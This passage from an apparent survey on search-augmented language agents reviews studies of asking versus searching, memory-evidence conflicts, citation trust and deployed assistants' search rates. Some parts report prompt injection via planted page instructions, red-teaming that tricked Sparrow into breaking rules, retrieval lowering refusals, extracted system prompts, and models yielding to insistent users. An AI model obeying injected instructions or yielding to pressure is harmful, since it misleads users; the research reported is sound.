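The table shows the percentage of right answers with different options available.

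| Model | Search only | Ask only | Search and ask | Given all the details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.5 | 25.2 | 13.7 | 67.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.8 | 12.9 | 10.0 | 71.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.3 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.3 | 15.2 | 11.7 | 65.3 |

The scores with search alone are low partly because Deng and colleagues revised any question that at least two of three strong models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, could answer without asking. The drop from the second column to the third is more informative. All four models were less accurate when they could search as well as ask, apparently because they searched when they should have asked. GPT-5 asked in 31% of its rounds and Claude Sonnet 4 in only 11%.

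In a separate test, Deng and colleagues made GPT-5 ask at least eight questions before answering, and its accuracy rose from 20% to 40%. It could evidently use the user's replies well but seldom asked for them. Claude Sonnet 4 improved only modestly. Asking often isn't enough by itself, since GPT-4o-mini asked in 74% of its rounds and was right only 7% of the time.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and training can change the behaviour. Mo and colleagues showed this by rewarding an agent for asking the user questions at the right moments. InteractComp could supply a similar reward without labels for each turn, because its answers are easy to check but hard to get right without asking. Deng and colleagues propose using it this way, but warn that too many questions can tire the user. An agent trained to ask would therefore need a penalty for each question, just as it needs one for each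 search.

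## Whether the reply follows the evidence or the model's memory

After a search, the reply can draw on the evidence or on the model's memory, and a citation doesn't show which. The difference matters to the user mainly when the two disagree and the agent has to choose between them.

### Four cases

| Memory | Evidence | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Answer and cite the evidence |
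| Wrong | Right | Follow the evidence |
| Right | Wrong | Keep the remembered answer and mention that the source disagrees |
| Wrong | Wrong | Search again, or admit uncertainty |

The agent doesn't know which row it is in. It can detect a disagreement, but any of the last three rows can produce one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that memory and evidence are both right on 40 questions out of 100, only the evidence is right on 35, only memory is right on 10, and neither is right on 15. An agent that always follows the evidence gets 75 right, and one that always trusts its memory gets 50. An agent that always chose correctly between them would get 85. To beat 75, an agent has to gain more right answers by trusting its memory on the 10 questions than it loses by rejecting good evidence on the 35. To do that, it needs clues such as how sure it is of its own answer, how plausible the page is,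 and whether the fact could have changed since training.

### Changing a fact in the source

The basic test of whether a reply follows the evidence is to alter a fact in the evidence and see whether the reply changes. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) did this with over 1,200 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, changing the answer on each page by varying amounts. A dose could become ten times larger or smaller, and a name like Bob Green could become Rob Greene or Blob Lawnface.

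When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the page was wrong, it followed the page 61% of the time and kept its answer 33%. Claude Opus, the best of the six models, followed the wrong page 31% of the time and kept its answer 59%. When the page was right and their own answer was wrong, both models followed the page about 90% of the time.

The accuracy score in *ClashEval* gives these two situations equal weight, so a model that always repeated the page, or always repeated its memory, would score 50%. Llama-3 scored 50%, GPT-4o 61.5% and Claude Opus 74.3%. Wrong pages are much rarer in ordinary searches, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, so trusting the page usually causes fewer errors there than in this test. Trusting memory can cause many errors. On the news questions, GPT-4o was right 9% of the time from memory and 97% of the time with the correct page.

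The models were less likely to adopt a page's answer when they had given their own a high probability. They were also less likely to adopt it the further it was from their own, so small, believable errors are the hardest to catch. For example, GPT-4o's answer from memory for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine was 20 mg, when the right figure was 30 mg. It switched to 45 mg when a page gave that figure but kept 20 mg when the page gave 300 mg.

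Wu and colleagues used token probabilities to choose between an answer generated with the page and one generated without it. Answers based on a page nearly always have high probabilities, so the software ranks each answer's average token probability against those of other answers generated the same way, and keeps the answer with the higher rank. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also made answers that followed a wrong memory despite a correct page about four times as common.

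Newer models still follow the text they are given, even when it is false. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 factual questions, each paired with one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. The table shows how often the models adopted the false answer (%).

| Model | Sentence shown with the question | Sentence shown after the model had answered | Instructed to use its own knowledge |
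|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

The last column comes from a separate test with 100 questions and seems to leave out replies that gave neither the false answer nor the remembered one. Even so, the instruction has a very large effect. GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini can evidently disregard a document, but they don't do so by default.

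These numbers overstate the problem in some ways. Without the false sentence, GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly and the other models fewer, so the models often didn't know the correct answer anyway. They may also take a bare sentence before a question as something the user wants them to accept, which is less likely with a web page. But most search agents read their evidence before they answer, as in the first column, where the models followed the false sentence most often.

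Once they had answered, four of the five models were clearly more likely to keep their answer despite contrary evidence when the fact was well known. GPT-5.5 changed its answer on 94.6% of the questions about obscure subjects and 71.0% of those about famous ones. Whether a fact changes over time may matter more than how well known it is. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are least likely to follow evidence about facts that change, and that this predicts their behavior better than popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when he measured change by the number of edits to a subject's database entry, but his questions were mostly about things that don't change, such as who directed a film. If models do follow evidence least on changing facts, they are most likely to disregard search results on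 the questions where a search is most useful.

### Removing a document

Altering a fact only works for a document that contains the answer. In a long search, a document can also matter because it influences what the agent looks up next. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of a question about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent first found a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. It put her name in its next query and found the answer. A reward that counted only passages containing the final answer would give the first search no credit.

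To measure such effects, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran an agent with 7 billion weights on 1,000 questions that link several facts. They deleted the documents the agent had read, one at a time, and replayed the run from the point of each deletion. They compared each replay with the original run on final answer quality, how much relevant material the next query found, and the number of turns. They rescaled these differences and added them up, so a document could count as useful even if it only saved the agent a turn.

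They also gave each document on its own to a model that had seen only the question, and checked whether the document improved that model's answer. Across 23,322 cases, this was almost unrelated to whether the agent needed the document. The rank correlation was −0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. In 35.7% of cases, the document helped the agent but not the other model.

As Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out, that percentage mostly repeats the lack of correlation between helping the reader and helping the agent. Only 3.3% of the documents helped the reader and 36.9% helped the agent, so 35.6% would help the agent alone if the two were unrelated. When the researchers used search-ranking scores instead of the reader, the share was 27.2%, though this check left out the 59% of cases where two ranking methods disagreed.

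Some of the measured help may also be due to chance. On average, deleting a document slightly improved the final answer and the next query, although it added a fraction of a turn. Almost any change to the input can alter a small model's run, and the altered run will often do worse by chance. Replaying runs after a harmless change, such as swapping two irrelevant documents, would show how much of the effect is noise.

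The study also measured how often names from the documents appeared in the agent's next query. Names more common in relevant documents than in irrelevant ones appeared 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents. This fits the Lingle example, but the count doesn't seem to exclude names already in the question, which the agent would probably have repeated anyway.

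### Putting the right page in front of the agent

An experimenter can also add evidence and see whether the agent uses it. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested this with agents that had already made a mistake in the conversation. They used BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Each model first answered from memory, and they then put its wrong answers back into the conversation as hints.

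In the first experiment, four open-weight models had no search tools and received passages that contained the right answer. The experiment tested two kinds of hint, a confident earlier statement by the assistant and an insistent user's request to confirm the wrong answer. The table shows how each hint changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Confident assistant | Insistent user |
|---|---|---|
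| Qwen3.5 | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 4 | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −16.1 | −32.9 |

Three of the models almost always corrected their own mistakes when shown the evidence. Nemotron often repeated its mistake, and its accuracy fell from 73% to 40% when the user was insistent. When gpt-oss gave up a correct answer under pressure from the user, it was more likely to decline to answer than to agree. Some of these refusals may be reasonable when the user asks it to confirm something false, but they still leave the user without the right answer.

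Pagadala and colleagues then let Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search, with and without a hedged version of the wrong hint. In one condition, they put a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results. The agent saw the page's title and a 500-character preview and had to decide whether to open it. In another, they put the decisive passage directly in the agent's context before it started searching.

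| Condition | Nemotron opened a decisive page, without / with hint (%) | Qwen3.5 opened a decisive page, without / with hint (%) | Accuracy gain, Nemotron | Accuracy gain, Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided search | 19 / 8 | 24 / 32 | – | – |
| Right page listed first | 38 / 46 | 40 / 36 | +10.0 | +22.0 |
| Passage in the context | Not needed | Not needed | +26.0 | +57.1 |

Even when the right page ranked first in the search results, the agents usually didn't open a page with the decisive evidence. Giving them the decisive passage helped much more than improving the ranking. The extra text alone doesn't explain this, because the decisive passage raised accuracy by 22.4 percentage points for Nemotron and 51.0 for Qwen3.5 compared with an uninformative passage. There were only 25 or 26 questions per agent, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain, and Nemotron's 10-point gain over unaided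 search from the better ranking could be chance.

In 19 of 51 runs with the decisive passage already in its context, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds and then returned no answer. With the same passages and no search tool, it answered correctly 89% of the time. So it could use the evidence but didn't stop searching once it had enough. An outcome reward would score these runs as wrong without distinguishing a failure to stop searching from a failure to use the evidence.

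A better search engine alone won't fix this. In a separate comparison with 100 questions, returning 20 results per search instead of five found 8.6 percentage points more of the documents that contained the answers, but raised accuracy by only 0.5 points, with a margin of error of more than five points.

### Training a model to choose between memory and evidence

The simplest training data contrasts answers that follow a given passage with answers that ignore it. *SI-FACT* (Fu, 2025) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model generate examples of both kinds, then trained it to tell them apart. The model scored 6.2% higher than the best earlier method on a measure of how well it used the passage. But a model can also raise its score on such a measure by following every passage, whether or not it is accurate.

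Training against misleading text has the opposite risk. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, built a test called MIST, with 1,000 questions in four versions. One version has no added text, and the others add a note that is misleading, correct or irrelevant. They trained models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of good and bad replies without a separate reward model. The loss for one pair is

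−log σ(β · [log(p_good / p⁰_good) − log(p_bad / p⁰_bad)])

where p is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, p⁰ is the probability before training, β is a constant, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Before training, the two ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good reply and halves that of the bad one, and β is 1, the loss falls to 0.22.

Sun and colleagues looked for questions that a model answered correctly until it was given a misleading note. They paired a correct reply, as the good example, with the reply that followed the note, as the bad one. Their method, SCOPE, presents this pair equally often with each of the four versions of the question. The table shows Llama-3.2-3B's percentage of correct answers on MIST.

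| Method | No note | Misleading note | Correct note | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 69.3 |
| Warning in the prompt | 69.0 | 62.0 | 77.2 | 71.1 |
| DPO, misleading notes only | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 70.6 |
| SCOPE | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 71.6 |

When trained only on misleading notes, the model learned to reject notes in general, so a correct note made it less accurate than no note at all. Balanced training avoided this. The damage was much smaller with another model, Qwen3-4B, whose score with correct notes fell from 98.1% to 95.4%. A plain warning in the prompt, which needs no training, made the model nearly as resistant to misleading notes as SCOPE did, but with slightly lower scores in the other columns.

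SCOPE's training questions were also mostly ones the model could answer without searching. The model therefore got little practice with questions that only the evidence answers correctly, which are the main reason to search.

Reinforcement learning can cover all four cases. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) presents Knowledgeable-R1, a method in which the model answers each question several times with a retrieved passage and several times without one. The method then treats the answers from memory as if the model had written them with the passage in view, and compares their rewards with those of the answers written with the passage. If the memory answers score higher, training makes the model more likely to give them even when it can see the passage.

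Answers from memory are usually worse, so ordinary training would soon make them very unlikely. The method therefore multiplies their negative advantages by a factor between 0.01 and 1, which it adjusts during training. This keeps answers from memory available for when the passage is wrong.

The table compares this method with ordinary GRPO, where every answer uses the passage. Both start from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The figures are percentages of correct answers on two sets of questions with real and altered passages.

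| What was right before training | Several altered facts, GRPO | Several altered facts, Knowledgeable-R1 | One altered fact, GRPO | One altered fact, Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and passage | 93.2 | 95.2 | 97.3 | 97.8 |
| Memory only | 46.5 | 79.6 | 62.5 | 66.0 |
| Passage only | 72.2 | 69.1 | 72.0 | 73.1 |
| Neither | 10.4 | 22.6 | 8.6 | 11.9 |

On the first set, the model gained 33 points when only its memory was right and lost 3 when only the passage was right. It gained much less on the second set. Half of the training passages were false, which is unrealistic for web search. But the method reportedly still resisted false passages better than GRPO when only 1% of the training passages were false.

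### Training a model to admit that the evidence is insufficient

A search can also return pages that are accurate but don't contain the answer. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, tested 39 models on 3,344 questions, each with two nearly identical contexts, one that supports an answer and one that lacks the key information. They told the models to answer only from the context and to reply "I don't know" if it didn't support an answer.

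On average across the test, 34 of the 39 models (the paper counts 35) answered without enough evidence more often than they declined when they had enough. Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights, answered 23% of the questions it should have declined and declined 7% of those it should have answered. Longer reasoning often made models more likely to answer without enough evidence. Qwen3.6 did so 28% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 57% with it on, though one of the Qwen3.5 models improved with reasoning.

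Zhang and colleagues then trained several models with GRPO. If the context is sufficient, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" −1. If it is insufficient, "I don't know" earns 1 and any answer −1. Let s be the chance that the context is sufficient, and q the chance of answering correctly if it is. Answering earns sq − (1 − s) on average, and declining earns (1 − s) − s, so answering pays when

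s > 2 / (3 + q)

If q is 0.8, the model should answer when it is more than 53% sure that the evidence is sufficient. That threshold may suit a quiz but is far too low for medical advice, where developers would want a larger penalty for answering without support.

The choice of training data mattered even more than the reward. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on questions that require several passages.

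| Training data | Answered without enough evidence (%) | Declined despite enough evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 6.5 |
| Sufficient contexts from several-passage questions, insufficient ones from single-passage questions | 63.4 | 2.6 |
| Sufficient contexts from single-passage questions, insufficient ones from several-passage questions | 3.3 | 95.6 |
| Both kinds of context for the same questions | 18.1 | 10.6 |

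In the third row, the model had learned to decline nearly every question that came with several passages, whatever they contained. Training with both versions of each question removes this shortcut. Results were best when about half of the examples had sufficient evidence. Llama models trained only on answerable examples never declined.

Even the best version declined more of the questions it could have answered than the untrained model did. Zhang and colleagues report that general abilities didn't suffer. Most scores held steady, but Qwen3-4B's score fell from 34.9% to 31.0% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge.

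Zhang and colleagues' training counts a right answer from memory as a failure if the context doesn't support it, while Knowledgeable-R1 rewards right answers wherever they come from. The first approach suits someone who asks what a contract says and wants only what is in it, and the second suits someone who asks for the capital of Australia and wants "Canberra" even if the search returned the wrong page. A chat assistant can serve both users by saying when an answer comes from memory, but neither reward trains it to do that.

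### Following a page too closely

Copying evidence word for word, as Sparrow often did, makes an answer easy to verify, so rewards for supported claims encourage it. A model that copies will also score perfectly on the altered-fact test. But a copied sentence may not quite answer the question, and it can become false outside its original setting. If a model copies "currently closed for repairs" from a 2019 page about a museum, its answer will be wrong once the museum reopens, even though the source supports every word. Training a model not to copy is also risky, because rewording everything gives it more chances to change the meaning.

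A page may also be deliberately wrong, or contain instructions aimed at the model, such as an order to recommend a certain product. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection, and it can work because the page enters the same context as the developer's real instructions. MIST doesn't test prompt injection, but it measures how easily a misleading note changes a model's answer. On questions that each model answered correctly without a note, adding a misleading one led to a wrong answer 10.5% of the time for GPT-5.5, 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 12.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate for Claude Opus 4.7 was 24.6%, so newer versions can improve quickly. The questions are mostly from quizzes and reasoning tests, and every misleading note was written to deceive, so these rates don't show how often live searches mislead users.

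## What grounded answers gain and lose

Evidence makes factual answers more accurate and easier to check. It can also make a bad answer more convincing and a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Correctness

Glaese and colleagues collected 200 conversations in which people asked factual questions and follow-ups, half with Sparrow@8 and half with the prompted model that never searches. Some of the paper's authors then checked the replies against outside sources and rated them on a five-step scale from false to true. They left out replies they were unsure about and replies that made no factual claim.

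| | True or mostly true (%) | True (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model without search | 63 | 44 |
| Sparrow@8 | 82 | 63 |

The 19-point gaps are too large to be chance, but search wasn't the only difference between the two systems. Sparrow had also gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and it picked each reply from eight candidates. The raters had helped build Sparrow, and they would have recognized it from the evidence in its transcripts. The two systems also got different questions, because people could ask whatever they liked. The raters judged only whether the claims were true, so a true reply that missed the point of the question still counted as correct.

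Comparisons that change little besides the search are more informative. Glaese and colleagues found that Sparrow's reinforcement learning model answered more TriviaQA questions correctly with evidence than without it in every category they compared, such as questions about people from a particular country. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that one search didn't help a smaller Llama model on TriviaQA, perhaps because it searched only Wikipedia. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) had a judge model score a small Llama model's answers from 1 to 5 against reference documents. Searching Wikipedia raised the average score from 2.15 to 2.95 on one set of questions. On another set, web search raised it from 3.30 to 3.59 or 3.68, depending on the search software. Evidence probably accounts for a good part of Sparrow's improvement, though these tests don't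 measure how much.

### Checking an answer, or declining to give one

Evidence also lets the reader check an answer without running a new search. On 115 questions from Natural Questions, raters judged 80% of GopherCite's answers supported and plausible. The dataset's own answers and passages scored 84%. Finding a good quotation is a large part of the task. When Menick and colleagues paired the dataset's correct answers with the most similar sentence from the right Wikipedia article, the score was 51%.

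GopherCite's 67% on explanation questions from Reddit somewhat overstates how well it answers such questions in general. Menick and colleagues kept only questions whose top-rated human answer contained a link, so someone had already found a source for each one.

GopherCite can also decline to answer when its reward model gives the best candidate a low score. When it attempted only the 70% of questions with the highest scores, more than 90% of its short answers and more than 80% of its explanations were supported and plausible. The table converts these percentages into counts per 100 questions, using exactly 90% and 80%.

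| | Good answers | Bad answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, attempting everything | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Short answers, attempting 70% | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| Explanations, attempting everything | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| Explanations, attempting 70% | 56 | 14 | 30 |

By declining 30 of the short questions, GopherCite loses 17 good answers and avoids 13 bad ones. That is worthwhile only if a bad answer does at least 1.3 times as much harm as a good one does good. On the explanation questions, it loses 11 good answers and avoids 19 bad ones, so declining is worthwhile even if a bad answer does only 0.6 times as much harm as a good one does good. The reward model is somewhat better than chance at choosing which questions to decline, since declining 30 of the short questions at random would lose 24 good answers and avoid only 6 bad ones.

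Menick and colleagues point out that GopherCite's 90% exceeds the human score of 84%, but the human answers covered every question. People would presumably also do better if they could skip the questions they found hardest.

Declining to answer can remove answers that look badly supported, but false answers can still get through if their evidence looks good. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, GopherCite answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters judged this answer supported and plausible, as they did its answer that Red Bull gives you wings. A reward model trained on such judgements would probably give both answers high scores. The raters' comments suggest that they knew the claims weren't literally true, so clearer instructions might have helped.

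Both questions come from TruthfulQA. GopherCite was less truthful there almost entirely because it gave fewer answers that were true but uninformative. Its answers were both truthful and informative 22% of the time, compared with 21% for the underlying model without search. On this benchmark, search and training made the system answer more often but barely increased how often it was right. Xie and colleagues found that newer models also abstain less when they can search.

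Some true statements have no short quotation to support them. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was an AI researcher. To prove this from sources, a system would have to check every president's occupation. A system that may say only what it can support with a quotation has to leave such statements out, even when they are obvious.

### Do people reward evidence or its appearance?

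Raters preferred Sparrow's answers to GopherCite's even though Sparrow's evidence supported its answers no more often, so people evidently judge answers on more than whether the evidence supports them.

In their main preference test, Glaese and colleagues started conversations from 200 messages, half from Reddit and half from people told to ask Sparrow factual questions. They compared each version of the agent with two prompted models, one that always searched and one that never did. Sparrow's training and reranking both made its replies more popular. But in a separate experiment without evidence or reranking, training on preferences alone still made replies much more popular than the prompted model's. Much of Sparrow's popularity may therefore have little to do with evidence.

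The people who held the 200 factual conversations also rated the agent's trustworthiness. They rated Sparrow trustworthy or very trustworthy 69% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompted model without search. The published margins of about six points look like single standard errors. If they are, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. If the gap is real, it could be due to either Sparrow's better answers or the quotations next to them.

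Experiments that vary only the citations can separate these two explanations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions. ChatGPT wrote the answers before the software searched the web for matching pages, so the citations couldn't have improved the answers. Some participants saw no citations. Others saw one or five, which were either relevant pages or random ones found for other people's questions.

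Citations raised trust even when they were random, though relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants had to hover over a citation to see its address, and they did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers. When they checked a random citation, they rated the answer 7.55 out of 10 on average, about the same as answers with no citation (7.73). Checking may have removed the trust that a random citation added, or suspicious people may have checked more. The statistics also appear to treat about 3,000 ratings as independent, though each person gave ten, so the results are less certain than they look.

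Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with 4,927 people chosen to represent US adults. They showed participants text from Google's AI Overviews and randomly added links to some of it. The links raised trust, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. Taken separately, only three of the nine topics showed a statistically clear effect, including inflation and jobs replaced by AI. Li and Aral also tried colouring parts of the text to show how confident the model was. This lowered trust, even when some of the colouring marked high confidence. A developer who wanted only to raise trust would therefore have more reason to add links, even invented ones, than to show how confident the model was.

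While these experiments measured trust in a single answer, *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied how people choose between two. Over seven weeks in the spring of 2025, visitors to a public website asked their own questions and compared replies from two anonymous models, both with web search. The study used 12,652 votes to estimate how features of a reply were related to its chance of winning. Its statistical model works much like a reward model, with a coefficient for each feature on a normalized scale. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so a reply with a one-unit lead in citations has a 55% chance of winning if the two are otherwise equal. The coefficient for length was 0.334, which gives a 58% chance.

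A language model then checked the citations in about 800 conversations against the pages they pointed to. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported their claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted their claim had no clear effect. These are only correlations, since models that cite a lot may be better in other ways, and a citation that doesn't support its sentence may still lead to a page the user wants. But the two coefficients are so close that voters don't seem to have distinguished much between supporting and irrelevant citations.

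The website's voters were also less likely to choose replies that cited Wikipedia. After looking at some of the rejected replies, Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or out of date. For example, one user who asked for sports news preferred a reply that cited a news outlet.

People sometimes do consider the quality of citations. *SciArena* (2025) describes a similar website for questions about scientific literature, where the coefficient for the number of citations was only 0.039. Voters preferred citations that supported the claim, and citations that contradicted it counted against a reply (−0.154). Perhaps people who ask about scientific papers are more likely to know the papers or look at them.

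The first commercial products already showed a mismatch between how well sources supported an answer and how much people liked it. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) asked four systems 1,450 questions in early 2023. Annotators rated how useful each answer seemed and checked its sentences against the cited pages.

| System | Sentences fully supported (%) | Citations that support their sentence (%) | Usefulness (1 to 5) |
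|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 |

YouChat's answers seemed the most useful, though their citations fully supported only about one sentence in nine. Across the four systems, the correlation between usefulness and the share of citations that supported their sentence was −0.96, but a correlation based on four points is weak evidence.

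Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains the pattern. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources, which made its citations accurate but sometimes made its answers irrelevant. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied sentences about biological evolution. YouChat copied less and could write something that at least appeared to answer the question. The explanation doesn't fit every system, since perplexity.ai copied the least and still had more accurate citations than YouChat.

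People reward the appearance of evidence, especially when they don't check it. A reward model trained only on such choices would reward citations whether or not they supported the answer. Sparrow's reward model was partly protected from this because it was also trained on raters' judgements of whether the evidence supported the answer, and the citation rewards of 2026 depend on checks of the cited pages.

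### Harmful requests

Glaese and colleagues also asked people to trick Sparrow into breaking a particular rule. It did so in 8% of these conversations, far less often than the prompted models. But training brought no improvement on five of the 18 rules tested, those forbidding stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice.

Sparrow's convincing search results may have contributed to the problem, as may the raters who didn't know the rules. Glaese and colleagues also collected less training data on these five rules, to protect raters from upsetting material. They didn't test these explanations separately, so it's unclear how much the search results contributed.

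Yu and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of search, because they tested the same models with and without it. They used GPT-4o-mini and four open-weight models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows how often the models refused requests from two safety tests, averaged over all five.

| | First test (%) | Second test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 97 | 84 |
| Wikipedia search | 80 | 63 |
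| Web search | 78 | 61 |
| Web search, with safety instructions | 86 | 70 |

Searching Wikipedia lowered refusals almost as much as searching the open web, so harmful websites can't be the main cause. Retrieving more text, or more accurate text, made little difference. Yu and colleagues conclude that having any retrieved text in the context changes how a model behaves. But their search agents also ran inside software with its own instructions, which may account for some of the drop in refusals. Adding instructions to consider safety before searching and before answering reversed only part of the drop.

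Even a page that argues against a harmful request can make a model more likely to comply. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found that such pages raised harmful compliance by an average of 25% compared with no page, and that the effect was strongest when the page was relevant to the request. This makes the problem hard to fix by improving the search engine, because a better search engine returns more relevant pages.

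The rule scores in Sparrow's reranking gave it some protection, but an agent trained only to give correct answers has no such check.

### Small talk, opinions and ideas

Many messages to chatbots have no single right answer to look up. Even on the *Search Arena* website, where every model could search, only 19% of messages asked for a simple fact. The rest included requests for recommendations, analysis and creative writing.

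Miroyan and colleagues tested how search affects ordinary requests by entering Gemini 2.5 Pro in a general chat arena, both with and without web search. They hid the citations so that these couldn't influence the votes. Users preferred the version with search in 143 of 544 comparisons and the version without in 156, and declared a tie in the other 245. The version with search did better on factual questions. The version without may have done better at processing text the user supplied, perhaps because it used more lists and headings, but its lead there could easily be chance. Creative requests and requests for guidance often ended in ties.

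Access to search therefore seems to do little harm to ordinary replies on average. The test doesn't show what happens when an agent bases every reply on evidence, because Gemini may not have searched when answering many of these messages.

In small talk, unnecessary evidence seems to make a reply worse. Sparrow's preference reward model gave lower scores to replies with evidence that wasn't needed. But the crowdworkers who tested Meta's chatbots found that the ones that searched were more engaging. Those conversations were often about somebody's interests, such as tennis. A search is much more likely to help there, by giving the chatbot a fact or two to mention, than in a reply to "How are you?"

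For creative requests, comparing two replies can miss a loss of diversity. Each idea may be good even if all the ideas resemble one another, and a user who sees only one won't notice. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) had models propose research ideas with and without scientific papers in the context, and measured diversity by how far apart the ideas were in meaning. When the models reasoned before answering, ideas based on the same papers were 17% to 25% less diverse than ideas written without any, across all five ways of choosing the papers.

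Using papers often improved the models' ideas but made them less varied, and the balance between quality and diversity depended on the topic. Giving the models different sets of papers restores some of the variety. A search may help a person who wants one solid idea. To produce twenty different ones, the agent should change its sources between attempts or write some ideas from memory first.

Questions of opinion raise a similar problem. Menick and colleagues warn that an answer with a single quotation can present one side of a dispute as fact. Sparrow's prompt addressed this by having the agent attribute opinions to an article, but one article still gives only one view. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (2026) tried to retrieve a wider range of views by adding information about opinions to the retrieval process. The spread in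 how strongly people felt grew by 27% among the top 20 results, with the largest increase for questions about business impact (39%) and the smallest for questions about people's experiences (6%).

However, more varied search results don't guarantee a more varied reply. Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026) found in *DIVERGE* that standard systems underuse the variety in the text they retrieve, because their designers often assume that each question has one correct answer. In the paper's method, an agent repeatedly reviews the viewpoints it has covered and looks for others. This roughly doubled the diversity of the answers with no noticeable loss of quality.

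Such methods suit questions with many good answers, such as where to go on holiday. If a user asks for the maximum dose of a drug, searching for alternative answers would only turn up wrong ones. The agent therefore has to recognise which kind of question it has been asked before it decides how to use the evidence.

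## How deployed assistants decide and cite

Companies that run commercial assistants shape the search decision through training and through instructions in the system prompt, a hidden text at the start of each conversation. To study the combined effect of training and instructions, Amani and colleagues collected 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, who had used their right under European law to obtain their own data. They also sent the same 1,000 messages to one model from each of the four companies.

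In the donated conversations, ChatGPT searched on only 6.1% of its turns, Grok on 5.6%, DeepSeek on 4.8% and Claude on 2.6%. These are averages over the users' whole histories, and the share was rising on all four platforms. The assistants searched often when asked about travel, weather and shopping, and rarely when asked about programming and maths. Models that reason at length searched more than other models on the same platform. This may be partly because they were trained with outcome rewards, which don't discourage searching, but people may also choose those models for harder questions.

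### Instructions and training

GPT-5.3-chat searched the web in response to 140 of the 1,000 messages, DeepSeek-v4-flash to 584, Grok-4.3 to 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 825. These counts don't measure how often people see a search in practice, because half of the messages came from conversations in which ChatGPT had searched. Every message was the first in its conversation, so the test included no follow-up questions.

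The models agreed more than the totals suggest. The published averages imply that all four searched the web in response to the same 129 or so messages, nearly all of the 140 for which GPT-5.3-chat searched. The models apparently identified the same core of messages that needed a search and differed in how many others they searched for.

To separate the effect of instructions from that of the model, Amani and colleagues used three OpenAI models whose system prompts outsiders had extracted and posted online. The instructions for o4-mini include the line "Err on the side of over-browsing". Those for GPT-5.3-chat list nine reasons to search, such as changing prices, unfamiliar terms, medical or legal questions and requests for sources. They also list cases where a search wouldn't help, including greetings, most creative writing and translating text the user supplied. Sparrow's developers made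 a similar distinction in their prompt for the search decision.

The researchers then gave each model the other models' search instructions. The table shows how many of the 1,000 messages led to a search.

| Model | GPT-5.3-chat's instructions | GPT-4.1-mini's instructions | o4-mini's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 145 | 169 |
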